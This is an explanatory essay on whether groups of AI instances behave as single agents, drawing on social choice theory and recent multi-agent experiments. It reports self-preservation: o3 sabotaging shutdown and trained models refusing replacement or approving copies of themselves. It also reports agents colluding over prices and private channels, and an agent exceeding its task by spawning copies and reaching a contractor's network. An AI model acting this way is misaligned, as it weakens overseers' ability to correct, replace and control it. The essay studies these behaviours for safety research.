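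The options can be ordered by how much force they involve, from diplomacy to blockade to air strike, and the circle depends on the Air Force ranking the middle one last. The State Department and the Navy each like an option less the further it lies from their favourite. If the Air Force did too, it would rank the blockade second, and the blockade would beat both alternatives. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always gives a consistent ranking when an odd number of voters have such single-peaked preferences. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, the one with equal numbers of voters on either side. That would be the Navy here, so an outsider could predict the group's choice from the Navy's preferences alone.

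### Could a better rule solve the problem?

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 what any rule could achieve if it had to turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. He set conditions that seem modest:

- The rule must work for any coherent rankings the members might have.
- It must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too.
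- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two.
- No member may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are more than two options. A group can still be coherent, but no rule that satisfies the other conditions can guarantee it. A state with a dominant leader is coherent because it has a dictator in Arrow's sense. Under strong outside pressure, the members' preferences are so similar that the combinations that would make the group incoherent never arise. The unitary model may work well in both cases, but it can stop working when the leader weakens or the pressure eases.

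A points system avoids cycles by scoring each option on its place in each member's full ranking. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their last. But in the example above, all three options receive six points, so the count doesn't produce a decision. Members can also gain by misreporting their rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a count among four options in which B beats A by 11 points to 10. A voter whose favourite is A can move B from second place to last, which cuts B's total to 9 and makes A the winner. The group's ranking may therefore reflect its members' tactics as much as their preferences.

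Governments can also cycle through the same policies without holding a vote, because different offices have the last word on different matters. Suppose the Navy decides whether to stop the enemy's ships, and the Air Force decides whether to fly over the enemy's territory. The Navy ranks flights alone first, stopping ships alone second, and doing nothing last. The Air Force ranks doing nothing first, flights alone second, and stopping ships alone last. If the government is doing nothing, the Navy starts stopping ships. Both services prefer flights alone to that, so they agree to switch. The Air Force then cancels the flights, and the government is back to doing nothing.

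The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this conflict is general. No rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimous wishes and give each member the final say over certain matters. A scaffold that gives each subagent authority over its own tools could face the same conflict if the subagents ranked the outcomes differently.

### Inconsistent beliefs

A group whose members all want the same thing can still contradict itself about the facts. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit later studied it as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three advisers agree that their government should attack if and only if the enemy's missiles are ready to fire and an air strike would destroy all of them.

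| | Are the missiles ready? | Would a strike destroy them all? | Should we attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Third adviser | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for an attack while a majority also rejects the attack. The group could vote on the facts and then apply the agreed rule, but it would then attack against the wishes of two of its three members. If it instead voted directly on whether to attack, it would hold back, even though a majority would disagree with each possible reason for holding back. An enemy who overheard the group accept both reasons for an attack could therefore still be wrong to expect one.

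In 2002 List and Pettit proved an impossibility theorem for judgments that resembles Arrow's theorem for preferences. No procedure can produce complete and consistent answers for every set of individual judgments if it gives all members equal weight and treats every question the same way. A group can still stay consistent if it always settles the facts first, but it will sometimes overrule most of its members on what to do. Jørgensen and colleagues summarize List and Pettit's later work as holding that a group is an agent in its own right when it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both.

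### A test based on prediction

It can be hard to tell from outside what a group believes or wants in that sense. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit suggests the more practical criterion of whether it makes sense to model the group as an agent. He borrows this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A corporation will often meet this criterion, but a random crowd won't. Kulveit is most interested in cases where both the group and its members meet it, so treating a group as an agent doesn't require ignoring the people in it. But he thinks the field lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents.

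Jørgensen and colleagues formalize the criterion by comparing two models of the same group. The detailed model includes every member, their options, the consequences, and how each member chooses, so an analyst can change what the members face and work out how they would adapt. The simple model replaces the group with a single decider with a utility function. A translation between the models specifies which members the decider stands for and which change in the simple model corresponds to a given change in the detailed one.

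The analyst then makes a change, for instance by raising what some members would lose in a war. There are two ways to predict the result. The analyst can work out how all the members respond and translate the outcome into the terms of the simple model, or can translate the change first and work out how the single decider responds. The simple model passes if both routes give the same probabilities for every change the translation covers, and also when nothing changes. Let y be the change, V the outcome in the detailed model and V* the outcome in the simple one. If τ translates outcomes and ω translates changes, the condition is

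P(τ(V) | y) = P*(V* | ω(y)).

The group is a collective agent if the single decider in the simple model also responds rationally to its utility function in all circumstances. In most of the paper, this means choosing whatever gives the highest expected utility, given what the others do. The three offices show why the test covers changed circumstances as well as past behaviour. A preference for air strikes would explain the group's original choice, but not its choice once diplomacy is no longer possible.

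A group can pass the test with a goal that none of its members has. An actor-critic algorithm, a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards, has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at the reward. But if a programmer changes which action earns the reward, an accurate critic will change its predictions and the actor will change its choice. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a simple one-step case, the two parts together pass the test as one agent that maximizes reward.

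Conversely, members with exactly the same goal can fail to behave as a single actor. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single decider would always choose 1 for both. But if both players are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there, an outcome the single-actor model leaves out. If each player assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, as a single actor would. Whether they count as one actor depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

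### When everything looks like an agent

Any test of this kind must not count everything as an agent. Suppose an analyst gives a filing cabinet a utility function that assigns the same value to every outcome. Whatever the cabinet does is then rational, because no other behaviour would have been better. The model makes no false predictions only because it is compatible with any behaviour.

Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such cases by defining a non-trivial agent as one whose way of choosing differs in at least two situations. The cabinet fails because it behaves the same way whatever changes. However, something that changes its behaviour haphazardly would meet the definition, and a constant utility function is compatible with that behaviour too. An analyst should therefore check that the proposed utility function rules some behaviour out.

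An agent must adapt, so a group whose members never change how they choose cannot be a non-trivial agent, provided that the simple model preserves the distinctions in the information its decider acts on. A fixed procedure may still react to events. A patrol with orders to fire on intruders will fire on every intruder, even if war has become more damaging to its side. A force made up entirely of such patrols would not count as a goal-directed actor, however complex its movements.

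### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues tried the method on larger groups by simulating five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country pollutes. Citizens gain from their country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their country's pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The detailed model treats every citizen as a player and finds an equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own action. The simple model has five players, the countries, each with a utility function of the same form.

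The researchers then reduced the benefit that citizens got from pollution, as a tax or a public campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate such changes into changes in the countries' utility functions, using 1,000 examples, and tested it on 500 new ones. Their baseline always predicted the original level of pollution, or the original average where the outcome depended on chance.

They tried three decision rules on the same citizens. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments make it in each citizen's interest to report honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country. The errors below are averaged over the tests and summed across the five countries.

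| Decision rule | Error with countries as single actors | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The citizens were the same throughout, so the contrast comes from the decision rule. The result for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism was largely predictable, because the sum of many utility functions of this form has the same form. Under this mechanism, each country is therefore exactly the kind of actor the simple model assumes, and the remaining error comes from estimation. The success under median voting is more informative, because no such formula guarantees it. But Black's result gives some reason to expect it, because each citizen's utility has a single peak once the other countries' pollution is fixed.

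A random dictator makes each country perfectly coherent on any one occasion, but the next draw may put someone with different preferences in charge. Much of the prediction error probably comes from this draw, which no forecast could anticipate and which also gave the baseline a large error. The experiment scored predictions of individual outcomes, but the formal test compares probabilities, so a model that treated each country as a lottery among possible leaders might pass it. The simulation shows only that a single utility function for each country, adjusted for changes in its citizens' preferences, predicts poorly when the decider keeps changing.

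The simulated countries are also far simpler than a government in a crisis. Their citizens all have the same kind of utility function, and the simulation calculates the equilibrium directly, whereas officials with a few days to act may never reach one. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and acknowledge that their models do not cover how agents learn, or the cycles that can arise when several agents keep adjusting to one another.

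They did not test language models, but they suggest applying the method to debate, a safety technique in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters worked together towards some other goal, and the method could help detect this. Allison could not rerun the Cuban missile crisis, but researchers can run the same group of AI instances many times, change one instruction or reward in each run, and compare the results with what a single decider would have done.

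## Do instances of one AI model share goals and decisions?

Copies of one AI model resemble each other far more closely than the officials of a government do, because they all start with whatever dispositions the model's training produced. A president who wants loyal departments has to find people who share his values and hope they don't change their minds, but a company can run a thousand instances of the same model without having to select each one separately.

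Copies can also communicate quickly. The agent's report from Cuba took nine days to reach the CIA, while an instance can send another its entire context in seconds. Instances also have fewer private interests to protect. They have no salaries or careers, and many stop running when their task ends, so they lack the usual motives for quarrels between departments.

If copies cooperate this easily, a capable AI system might have good reasons to work as a population, and an outsider might be able to treat that population as a single actor without much error. Several small agents can cost less to run than one large one, and they can try different strategies at the same time. They can also act in places too far apart for central control. For example, a spacecraft near Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth before every manoeuvre. However, when each agent sees only part of the evidence, all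 of them may miss a pattern that a single reader would have noticed.

Copies might even coordinate without exchanging messages. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Kulveit suggests that AI systems can do this if they make the same predictions about how systems like them will behave, and if each takes its own prediction as evidence of what the others predict. For example, two instances that lose contact might both look for a message in the same folder, because each would have left one there. The essay is named after a grove in Utah where about 47,000 genetically identical aspens grow from one root system, so the grove can be seen as many trees or as one organism.

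### What copies do not share

Instances with identical weights can pursue different goals. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, traces an AI agent's goals to six sources: its initial training data, two kinds of later training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, and the environment it works in. Copies share the three training sources but can differ in the others. If a buyer and a seller each use an agent that runs on the same model, the two agents have opposite tasks from the start.

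The same weights can also produce different characters. Kulveit gives the example of a model that plays a polite assistant under one set of instructions and could play a sneaky one under another. He adds that a developer could probably reproduce a character fairly well by training a different model on enough examples of it. If so, two instances with different weights might have more similar values than two instances with the same weights.

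Copies also differ in memory and permissions. An instance that has spent a day on a task has read thousands of documents and messages that the others haven't. One instance may be able to search files while another can spend money, and the scaffold may stop them from contacting each other, as in Anthropic's research system. Such a group has a division of labour and separate records, like a government department, even though a single training run produced all the instances.

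### Values, information and decisions

A group has unity of values if its members rank outcomes the same way, unity of information if they know the same things, and unity of decision if they make one choice that binds them all. It can have any one of these without the other two.

Suppose states A and B are still disputing the territory worth 100, a war would cost A 10, and B offers A 60. Two instances of the same model negotiate for A, and both want the best result for A. One has read a report that gives A a 0.6 chance of winning a war, so it expects 50 from fighting and would accept the offer. The other has read a report that gives A a 0.8 chance, so it expects 70 and would refuse. If each can answer B directly, B may receive both an acceptance and a refusal, even though the two instances have the same values.

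Now suppose both instances have read the first report, but a user has told one to reach a settlement today and the other to gain as much territory as possible. The first instance accepts 60, and the second holds out for something close to 70. A shared memory would have ended the earlier disagreement, but it can't end this one because the instances already have the same information and differ in their values.

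Finally, suppose the instances have different reports and different instructions, but only the orchestrator can reply to B. It gets input from both instances and accepts 60. B receives one answer, although the system is united only in its decisions.

The parts of a system can reach a single decision through agreement or through control. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit compares a person who suppresses some of their own motives, in a kind of "internal dictatorship", with one whose different desires have come to trust the whole. He wants a theory that could describe both, including cases where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts. B would see the same acceptance in either case, but an acceptance imposed by the orchestrator may not last if the orchestrator loses control.

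A reader's comment on that dialogue gives an example in which two agents each have a goal but the pair has none. Each agent can choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin. If both flip, each may be trying to stop an opponent from guessing its choice. A single player controlling both would have no reason to prefer two coin flips, because it could pick the combination of heads and tails it liked best.

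When the parts of a system share the same information, however, it is hard for them to fight at all. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fence. You can easily stage a fight, but a real one is difficult because the same brain knows what both hands are about to do. He argues that many AI safety proposals set AI systems against each other, and that their results depend on who the players really are. Two instances with separate contexts can surprise each other, unlike two hands, so the comparison fits best when the instances share a memory.

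### "The task" and "my task"

Two copies can have opposed interests even if training gave them the same goal. This happens when the goal refers to whoever holds it. Arbel and colleagues call such goals "indexical" and give the example of wanting to climb Kilimanjaro, which a friend's climb would not satisfy. They suggest that a model trained to be helpful might want the user to get help, or might want to be the one who helps. Both goals would usually earn the same reward in training, so the developer can't easily tell which one the model learned.

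Whether copies of a model want the same outcome matters when resources are scarce. Suppose two copies have ten hours of computing time between them, and each needs eight hours to finish its task. If both want as many tasks as possible to pass, they only have to agree on which task to finish, and any rule for choosing will do. If each wants its own task to pass, they are in conflict, because only one can have eight hours. Making the copies more alike would not end the conflict, just as being genetically identical does not stop plants from competing for light, because "my task passes" would still refer to a different task in each copy.

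If sixteen hours were available, both tasks could pass and the copies would have no conflict. With only ten, a self-referring goal also gives each copy a reason to mislead the other. A copy that exaggerates how close it is to finishing may get the eight hours, and because the other copy knows this, it has less reason to believe the claim. Two instances with identical weights and a fast channel between them can therefore still face Fearon's problem of private information and incentives to misrepresent it.

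### A Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of two players who would both gain from cooperating but are each tempted not to. Suppose two copies must choose at the same time whether to share a tool fairly (cooperate) or take more than their share (defect). The table shows how many points one copy receives towards its own task.

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
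|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| This copy defects | 5 | 1 |

The dilemma arises only because each copy cares about its own points. If both cared about the total, each would cooperate whatever the other did, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other copy cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects.

Whether two such copies should cooperate depends on how they reason about each other. A causal reasoner counts only the effects of its own choice. Let p be the probability that the other copy cooperates, which this copy can't influence. Cooperating yields 3p on average, and defecting yields 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, so a causal reasoner defects no matter how similar the copies are.

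An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as evidence of what the other copy will choose. Let q be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, from defecting. Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, so q must be greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. If the copies match nine times in ten, the reasoner expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

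Douglas Hofstadter tried these payoffs on twenty friends, as he described in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He sent them a letter asking each to choose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect. Each choice would count against all nineteen others. If everyone cooperated, each would win $57, and if everyone defected, each would win $19. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the matter, all rational players must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren on opposite coasts will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. They should therefore compare only the two outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, and cooperate.

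His friends mostly disagreed. Of the first seven whose replies he described, five defected, and one of the two who cooperated had flipped a coin. The defectors included Robert Axelrod, who had shown how well cooperative strategies do when the game is repeated. Hofstadter's premise that all the players reason alike is much more plausible for copies of one AI model than for twenty people. But copies that reason alike won't necessarily cooperate. If they are all causal reasoners, they will all defect and each will get 1 point.

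In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher Lewis (1979) had already considered players who resemble each other. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take or leave a visible $1,000, and will receive $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected them to leave it. Lewis pointed out that the best way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of them in the same situation. The other prisoner is a replica, though usually a poor one. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner is offered $1,000, and receives $1,000,000 if the other turns the offer down. An evidential reasoner will turn down the $1,000 even if the other prisoner is a poor replica, because $1,000 is so small by comparison that the chance of their choices matching only has to be above 0.5005.

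Lewis would have taken the $1,000 even if he were certain that the other prisoner would do the same. He had no control over whether he received the million, so refusing the $1,000 would only make him poorer. Leslie (1991) replied that this underrates what an exact double makes possible. Leslie imagined a double in the other half of the universe who was bound to throw a stone whenever he did. By throwing his own stone, he could ensure that the double threw one too, which he called "quasi-causing" the other throw. He accepted that this was not true causation but thought it just as good for getting things done.

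Real instances are not exact doubles, because their contexts differ and models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose an instance thinks its model's rate of cooperation is equally likely to be 90 or 10 per cent. If it then finds itself cooperating, it should be 90 per cent confident that the rate is 90 per cent. The probability that another copy also cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. That is above 5/7, so an evidential reasoner would cooperate. If the two possible rates were 80 and 20 per cent, the probability would be 0.68, and the reasoner would defect. It would also defect if it already knew how often its model cooperates, because it would then learn nothing new about the other copy from its own choice.

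The argument also assumes that the two players face the same choice. An orchestrator deciding whether to trust a report and a subagent deciding whether to exaggerate it have different options, so neither can decide by asking what would happen if both did the same thing. Experiments are needed to find out how often copies make the same choice in practice. Even if copies don't cooperate with each other, B may be able to predict their behavior, and if one instance breaks a truce, B might take that as a warning that the others will too.

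### How many agents are there?

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself. The copies consult another company's model, a group of small open-source agents and the house's Alexa, and some of these agents exchange data with a network-mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and none of the remaining agents admits to approving the connection. Even if the investigators ignore every other model, it is unclear whether the original agent and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

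Counting by weights gives one actor, but that actor also includes every other customer's copies of the same model. If A and B both used the model to negotiate, both sides of the dispute would count as a single actor. Counting by computer works no better, because one conversation can move among chips in several data centres. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers to count by conversation. On his view, a user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the alternatives Chalmers considered as the model itself, the hardware running it, and a virtual instance of it. Counting by conversation suits a chat with one user, but it would treat a team of instances working towards a single result as a separate agent for each conversation.

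Arbel and colleagues propose counting AI agents by their goals. They illustrate why with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is equally happy when either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. The article also proposes a new kind of company, run by AI agents, that would give them reasons to group themselves by their goals.

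This way of counting works well for threats, because a threat against one instance will not deter the others unless they care what happens to it. It works less well for promises. Two allied states may both want to contain a third, but neither can sign a treaty for the other. To know whether an instance's promise will bind the rest of A's system, B must know who makes the decisions as well as what the instances want.

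| What defines one agent | The original agent and its 17 copies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One agent | Also includes copies working for an opponent |
| Running instance | 18 agents | Some instances may last only for a moment |
| Conversation | Up to 18 agents | Splits a team that pursues one result |
| Goals | One or more, depending on what each wants | Goals are hard to observe and can change |

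Arbel and colleagues describe further complications. Agents built on different companies' models may work as a team. An agent may continue for months while its weights, instructions and memories change one by one. Someone can copy an agent's weights alone, its weights and instructions, or both along with the entire conversation. Two instances may behave the same way while pursuing different goals, so watching them briefly may not reveal how many agents there are.

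How we count AI systems affects safety policy. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of the models it retires, partly because models have sometimes acted to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this can reassure a model only if it is trying to preserve its weights. They also cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt warned that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak because the warning also made the shutdown sound final, which might have increased resistance for other reasons.

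### Teaching a model what "I" means

Training can change whether a model treats a copy as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of each of five open-weight models to use "I" for different things: its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues describing what it was and when it would cease to exist. They removed statements of preference or intention so that the dialogues would not directly teach the models how to behave.

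They then described an identical deployment, with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. In another scenario, a maintainer planned to shut the model down and give its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated one. These are the averages across the five models.

| What "I" means | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
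|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, no added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The original models almost never identified with another deployment of the same weights, and were slightly more willing to hand their work to a stranger than to a copy. Most of the versions that learned a broader meaning of "I" were much more willing to be replaced by a copy than by a stranger. The version that identified with its running instance behaved more like an official defending a post, and refused to be replaced by either one about nine times in ten or more.

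A broader sense of self also made the models more willing to be copied. About 15 per cent of the time, the original models approved a proposal to copy their own deployment, even though the copy would not help with any task. The four versions whose "I" could exist in several places at once approved it between 42 and 53 per cent of the time. A developer who trained copies to see themselves as one actor, to prevent conflict among them, might therefore also make them more likely to approve further copies of themselves.

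All of these were answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and the models had no tools. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also didn't make two copies compete for anything. A model that says a copy is someone else might still cooperate with it, as people do with their colleagues.

### Comparing instances with officials

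Most of the differences between instances resemble ones in Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis. Differences that come from information and routine fit his organizational process model (Model II), while those that come from roles and private aims fit his bureaucratic politics model (Model III).

| Difference between instances | A similar case in 1962 | Allison's model |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts and memories | Shipping analysts saw the freighters riding high but had no report of missiles | II |
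| Fixed instructions | Soviet crews built missile sites as they had at home | II |
| Tools and permissions | The CIA and the Air Force each had pilots for the U-2 | II, or III when they compete for control |
| Assigned roles | The military chiefs argued for an attack | III |
| Self-referring goals | Officials protected their careers and departments | III |

Two instances can differ even if their contexts and goals are the same, because an AI model chooses its words partly at random. Neither the unitary-actor model nor the organizational model accounts for this. The role in an instance's instructions may also predict its position better than an official's job does, because the instance has no earlier career. McNamara's post, for example, was a poor guide to his views.

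The comparison fails when someone copies an instance. Suppose three subagents settle disputes by majority vote, and one of them has permission to start new instances. If it makes two copies of itself and they can vote, it controls three of the five votes and can decide every dispute. A department in Washington could not win an argument this way, because it cannot copy its secretary. Copying can also help whoever is in charge. An operator can run an instance again without its assigned role to see whether its estimate changes, whereas Kennedy could not have put the same question to a second General Sweeney who had never worked for the Air Force.

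An operator can also reset an instance by clearing its context. The instance then has no memory of any dispute, whereas an official who loses an argument remembers it and may delay the policy or leak it to the press. But the reset also erases whatever the instance learned and any record of what it promised. Because its weights are unchanged, it may well repeat the behaviour that led to the reset, whereas a president who dismisses an official can replace them with a different person.

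An operator can also merge two instances by giving both their contexts to a third, or by training the model on both. This may settle a disagreement about facts, but it doesn't make incompatible tasks compatible. An instance that takes over both tasks from the earlier example still has ten hours of computing time and needs sixteen. But it no longer has a rival to mislead, and it can give the more important task its eight hours.

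## How well do groups of AI agents coordinate in experiments?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers put groups of language models into simulated markets, hospitals and software teams. If a group is a unitary actor, it should respond when its incentives change, and its parts should not work against each other. A group that runs on routines should carry on much as before despite the change. If the members bargain with each other, the result should depend on their roles and aims.

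Separate players cooperate when each expects to gain, so cooperation in a game does not prove that the agents act as a single decision-maker. The experiments are therefore most informative where cooperation fails or where its benefits are uneven.

### Four copies in a market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether agents cooperate more when they share a model. In each market, four firms sold similar products and set their prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds. A language model ran each firm and was told to maximize its long-run profit. The agents could see the prices from the last 20 rounds but couldn't send messages. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations of models.

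If each firm charged the price that was best for it given the other firms' prices, all four would charge 1.33 and each would earn 0.08 per round. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each would earn 0.20. If one firm then cut its price to 1.50, it would earn 0.34 and the others would earn 0.08 each. A separate firm would be tempted to make this cut, but a single owner of all four would not, because total profit would fall from 0.80 to 0.58.

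Lee's collusion index is (average profit − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08), which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. These are the results for eight of the combinations.

| Models running the four firms | Average collusion index | Markets with a stable price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
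| Four GPT | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The market that came closest to behaving like a single owner contained two different models. Across all combinations, same-model markets averaged 0.40 and mixed markets 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of agents running on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash chose how much to produce. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs.

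Copies made matching choices, but this didn't always help them. Every Gemini firm in the study opened at a price of 3.00. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price also ended at 3.00, which was so high that most customers bought nothing. Each firm in those markets earned about 0.03 per round, less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described the arrangement in their notes as stable and cooperative. A single owner of all four firms would have had good reason to lower their prices together.

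These results fit the routine-based picture best. Gemini and Claude firms each opened at a fixed price, adjusted it for about 30 rounds, and then mostly stopped responding. When a rival undercut a Gemini firm after that point, the firm lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. DeepSeek firms charged an average of six cents less than the Gemini firms they were paired with, and earned more as a result.

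The prompt didn't say which models ran the other firms, so the agents had no reason to treat their own choices as evidence of what a copy would do. Researchers could test that argument directly by running the same market with and without a sentence telling the agents that their rivals are copies. Lee also set the models to reason as little as possible and warns that larger models may behave differently.

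### Private channels

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, looked for collusion inside teams that were supposed to share a goal. In most teams, all the agents ran on the same model. The agents divided up software jobs, arranged hospital transfers or scheduled meetings, discussing the task before acting. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel but didn't tell them to favour each other. They tested 19 models on ten versions of the task, with two runs of each.

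The researchers measured each agent's regret, the reward it missed by not choosing its best action given what the others did. A pair gained an advantage if its average regret fell relative to that of the other agents. The private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel made no difference and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would rise in 11 or more models about one time in three.

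The channel also let the pair send more messages, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the extra messages from the effect of secrecy. In one private message, an agent told its partner which job it was taking and suggested they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would.

When the researchers told the pair to maximize its own joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in a hundred. This fits the internal-bargaining picture, since part of a team pursued its own interest and its success depended on its position. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent who controlled shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments. Allison would have expected the same of officials who controlled something their colleagues needed.

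The colluding agents often made plans that they didn't carry out. When the two claimed authority over the other agents or offered to trade favours, they sometimes both went for the same job because it was the best one for each of them. In the worst case, this raised the pair's regret to 2.77 times what it had been without those tactics. Thinking alike may lead agents to choose the same job unless one agrees to take the second-best one.

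The 19 models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. Each team also had only one short task, so it could not build up an arrangement over weeks. Nakamura and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a real case of agents using message boards to pursue an objective they had not been assigned.

### Roles and incentives

An agent's role can influence its choices more than the rewards on offer do. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had one model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between a green action and a harmful one without seeing the others' choices. For example, the industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, and the activist could campaign or stay quiet.

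The researchers used 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, all four agents choosing the green action was an equilibrium, meaning none could gain by switching alone. In the other 12, all four choosing the harmful action was an equilibrium. The researchers varied whether the agents received a description of their character and motives and whether they saw a full table of payoffs. They tested four small open-weight models (two versions of Qwen, one of Llama and one of Mistral) and repeated each combination five times.

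Agents given a character description almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when the table showed that it was in their individual interest. When the researchers removed the description and showed the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached it 65 to 90 per cent of the time, but Llama and Mistral still didn't. In the green scenarios, the same change reduced the rate at which the larger Qwen model reached an equilibrium from 96.1 to 16.6 per cent.

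These figures don't show how many agents ignored their payoffs. The harmful equilibrium needs all four agents, so an activist who campaigns regardless of its payoffs will prevent it even if the other three follow their incentives. But the two conditions differ too much for an analyst to predict the Qwen agents' behaviour from payoffs alone.

These agents' roles seem to have predicted their choices better than McNamara's post predicted his. However, the agents had no chance to bargain, so the result mainly supports the routine-based picture. The models had at most about 32 billion weights, and the differences between them suggest the result may not hold for much stronger models.

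### What McEntire's 28 out of 28 means

Organizing agents into a team can also make them perform worse. According to a widely repeated comparison, single agents succeeded in all 28 attempts, while a hierarchy failed 36 per cent of the time and a self-organized swarm 68 per cent. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *Agentworld* (2026) gives these figures, citing a CIO.com report on research by Jeremy McEntire, a software engineering manager. The research appeared as a preprint, *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026).

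In Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, McEntire described an experiment in which he had four kinds of AI system build an application backend out of seven services. The systems were a single agent, a coordinator with workers, a swarm of eight agents that communicated only through shared files, and a pipeline with a review between stages. They all used the same model and had the same $50 budget, and he scored them on criteria he had set in advance.

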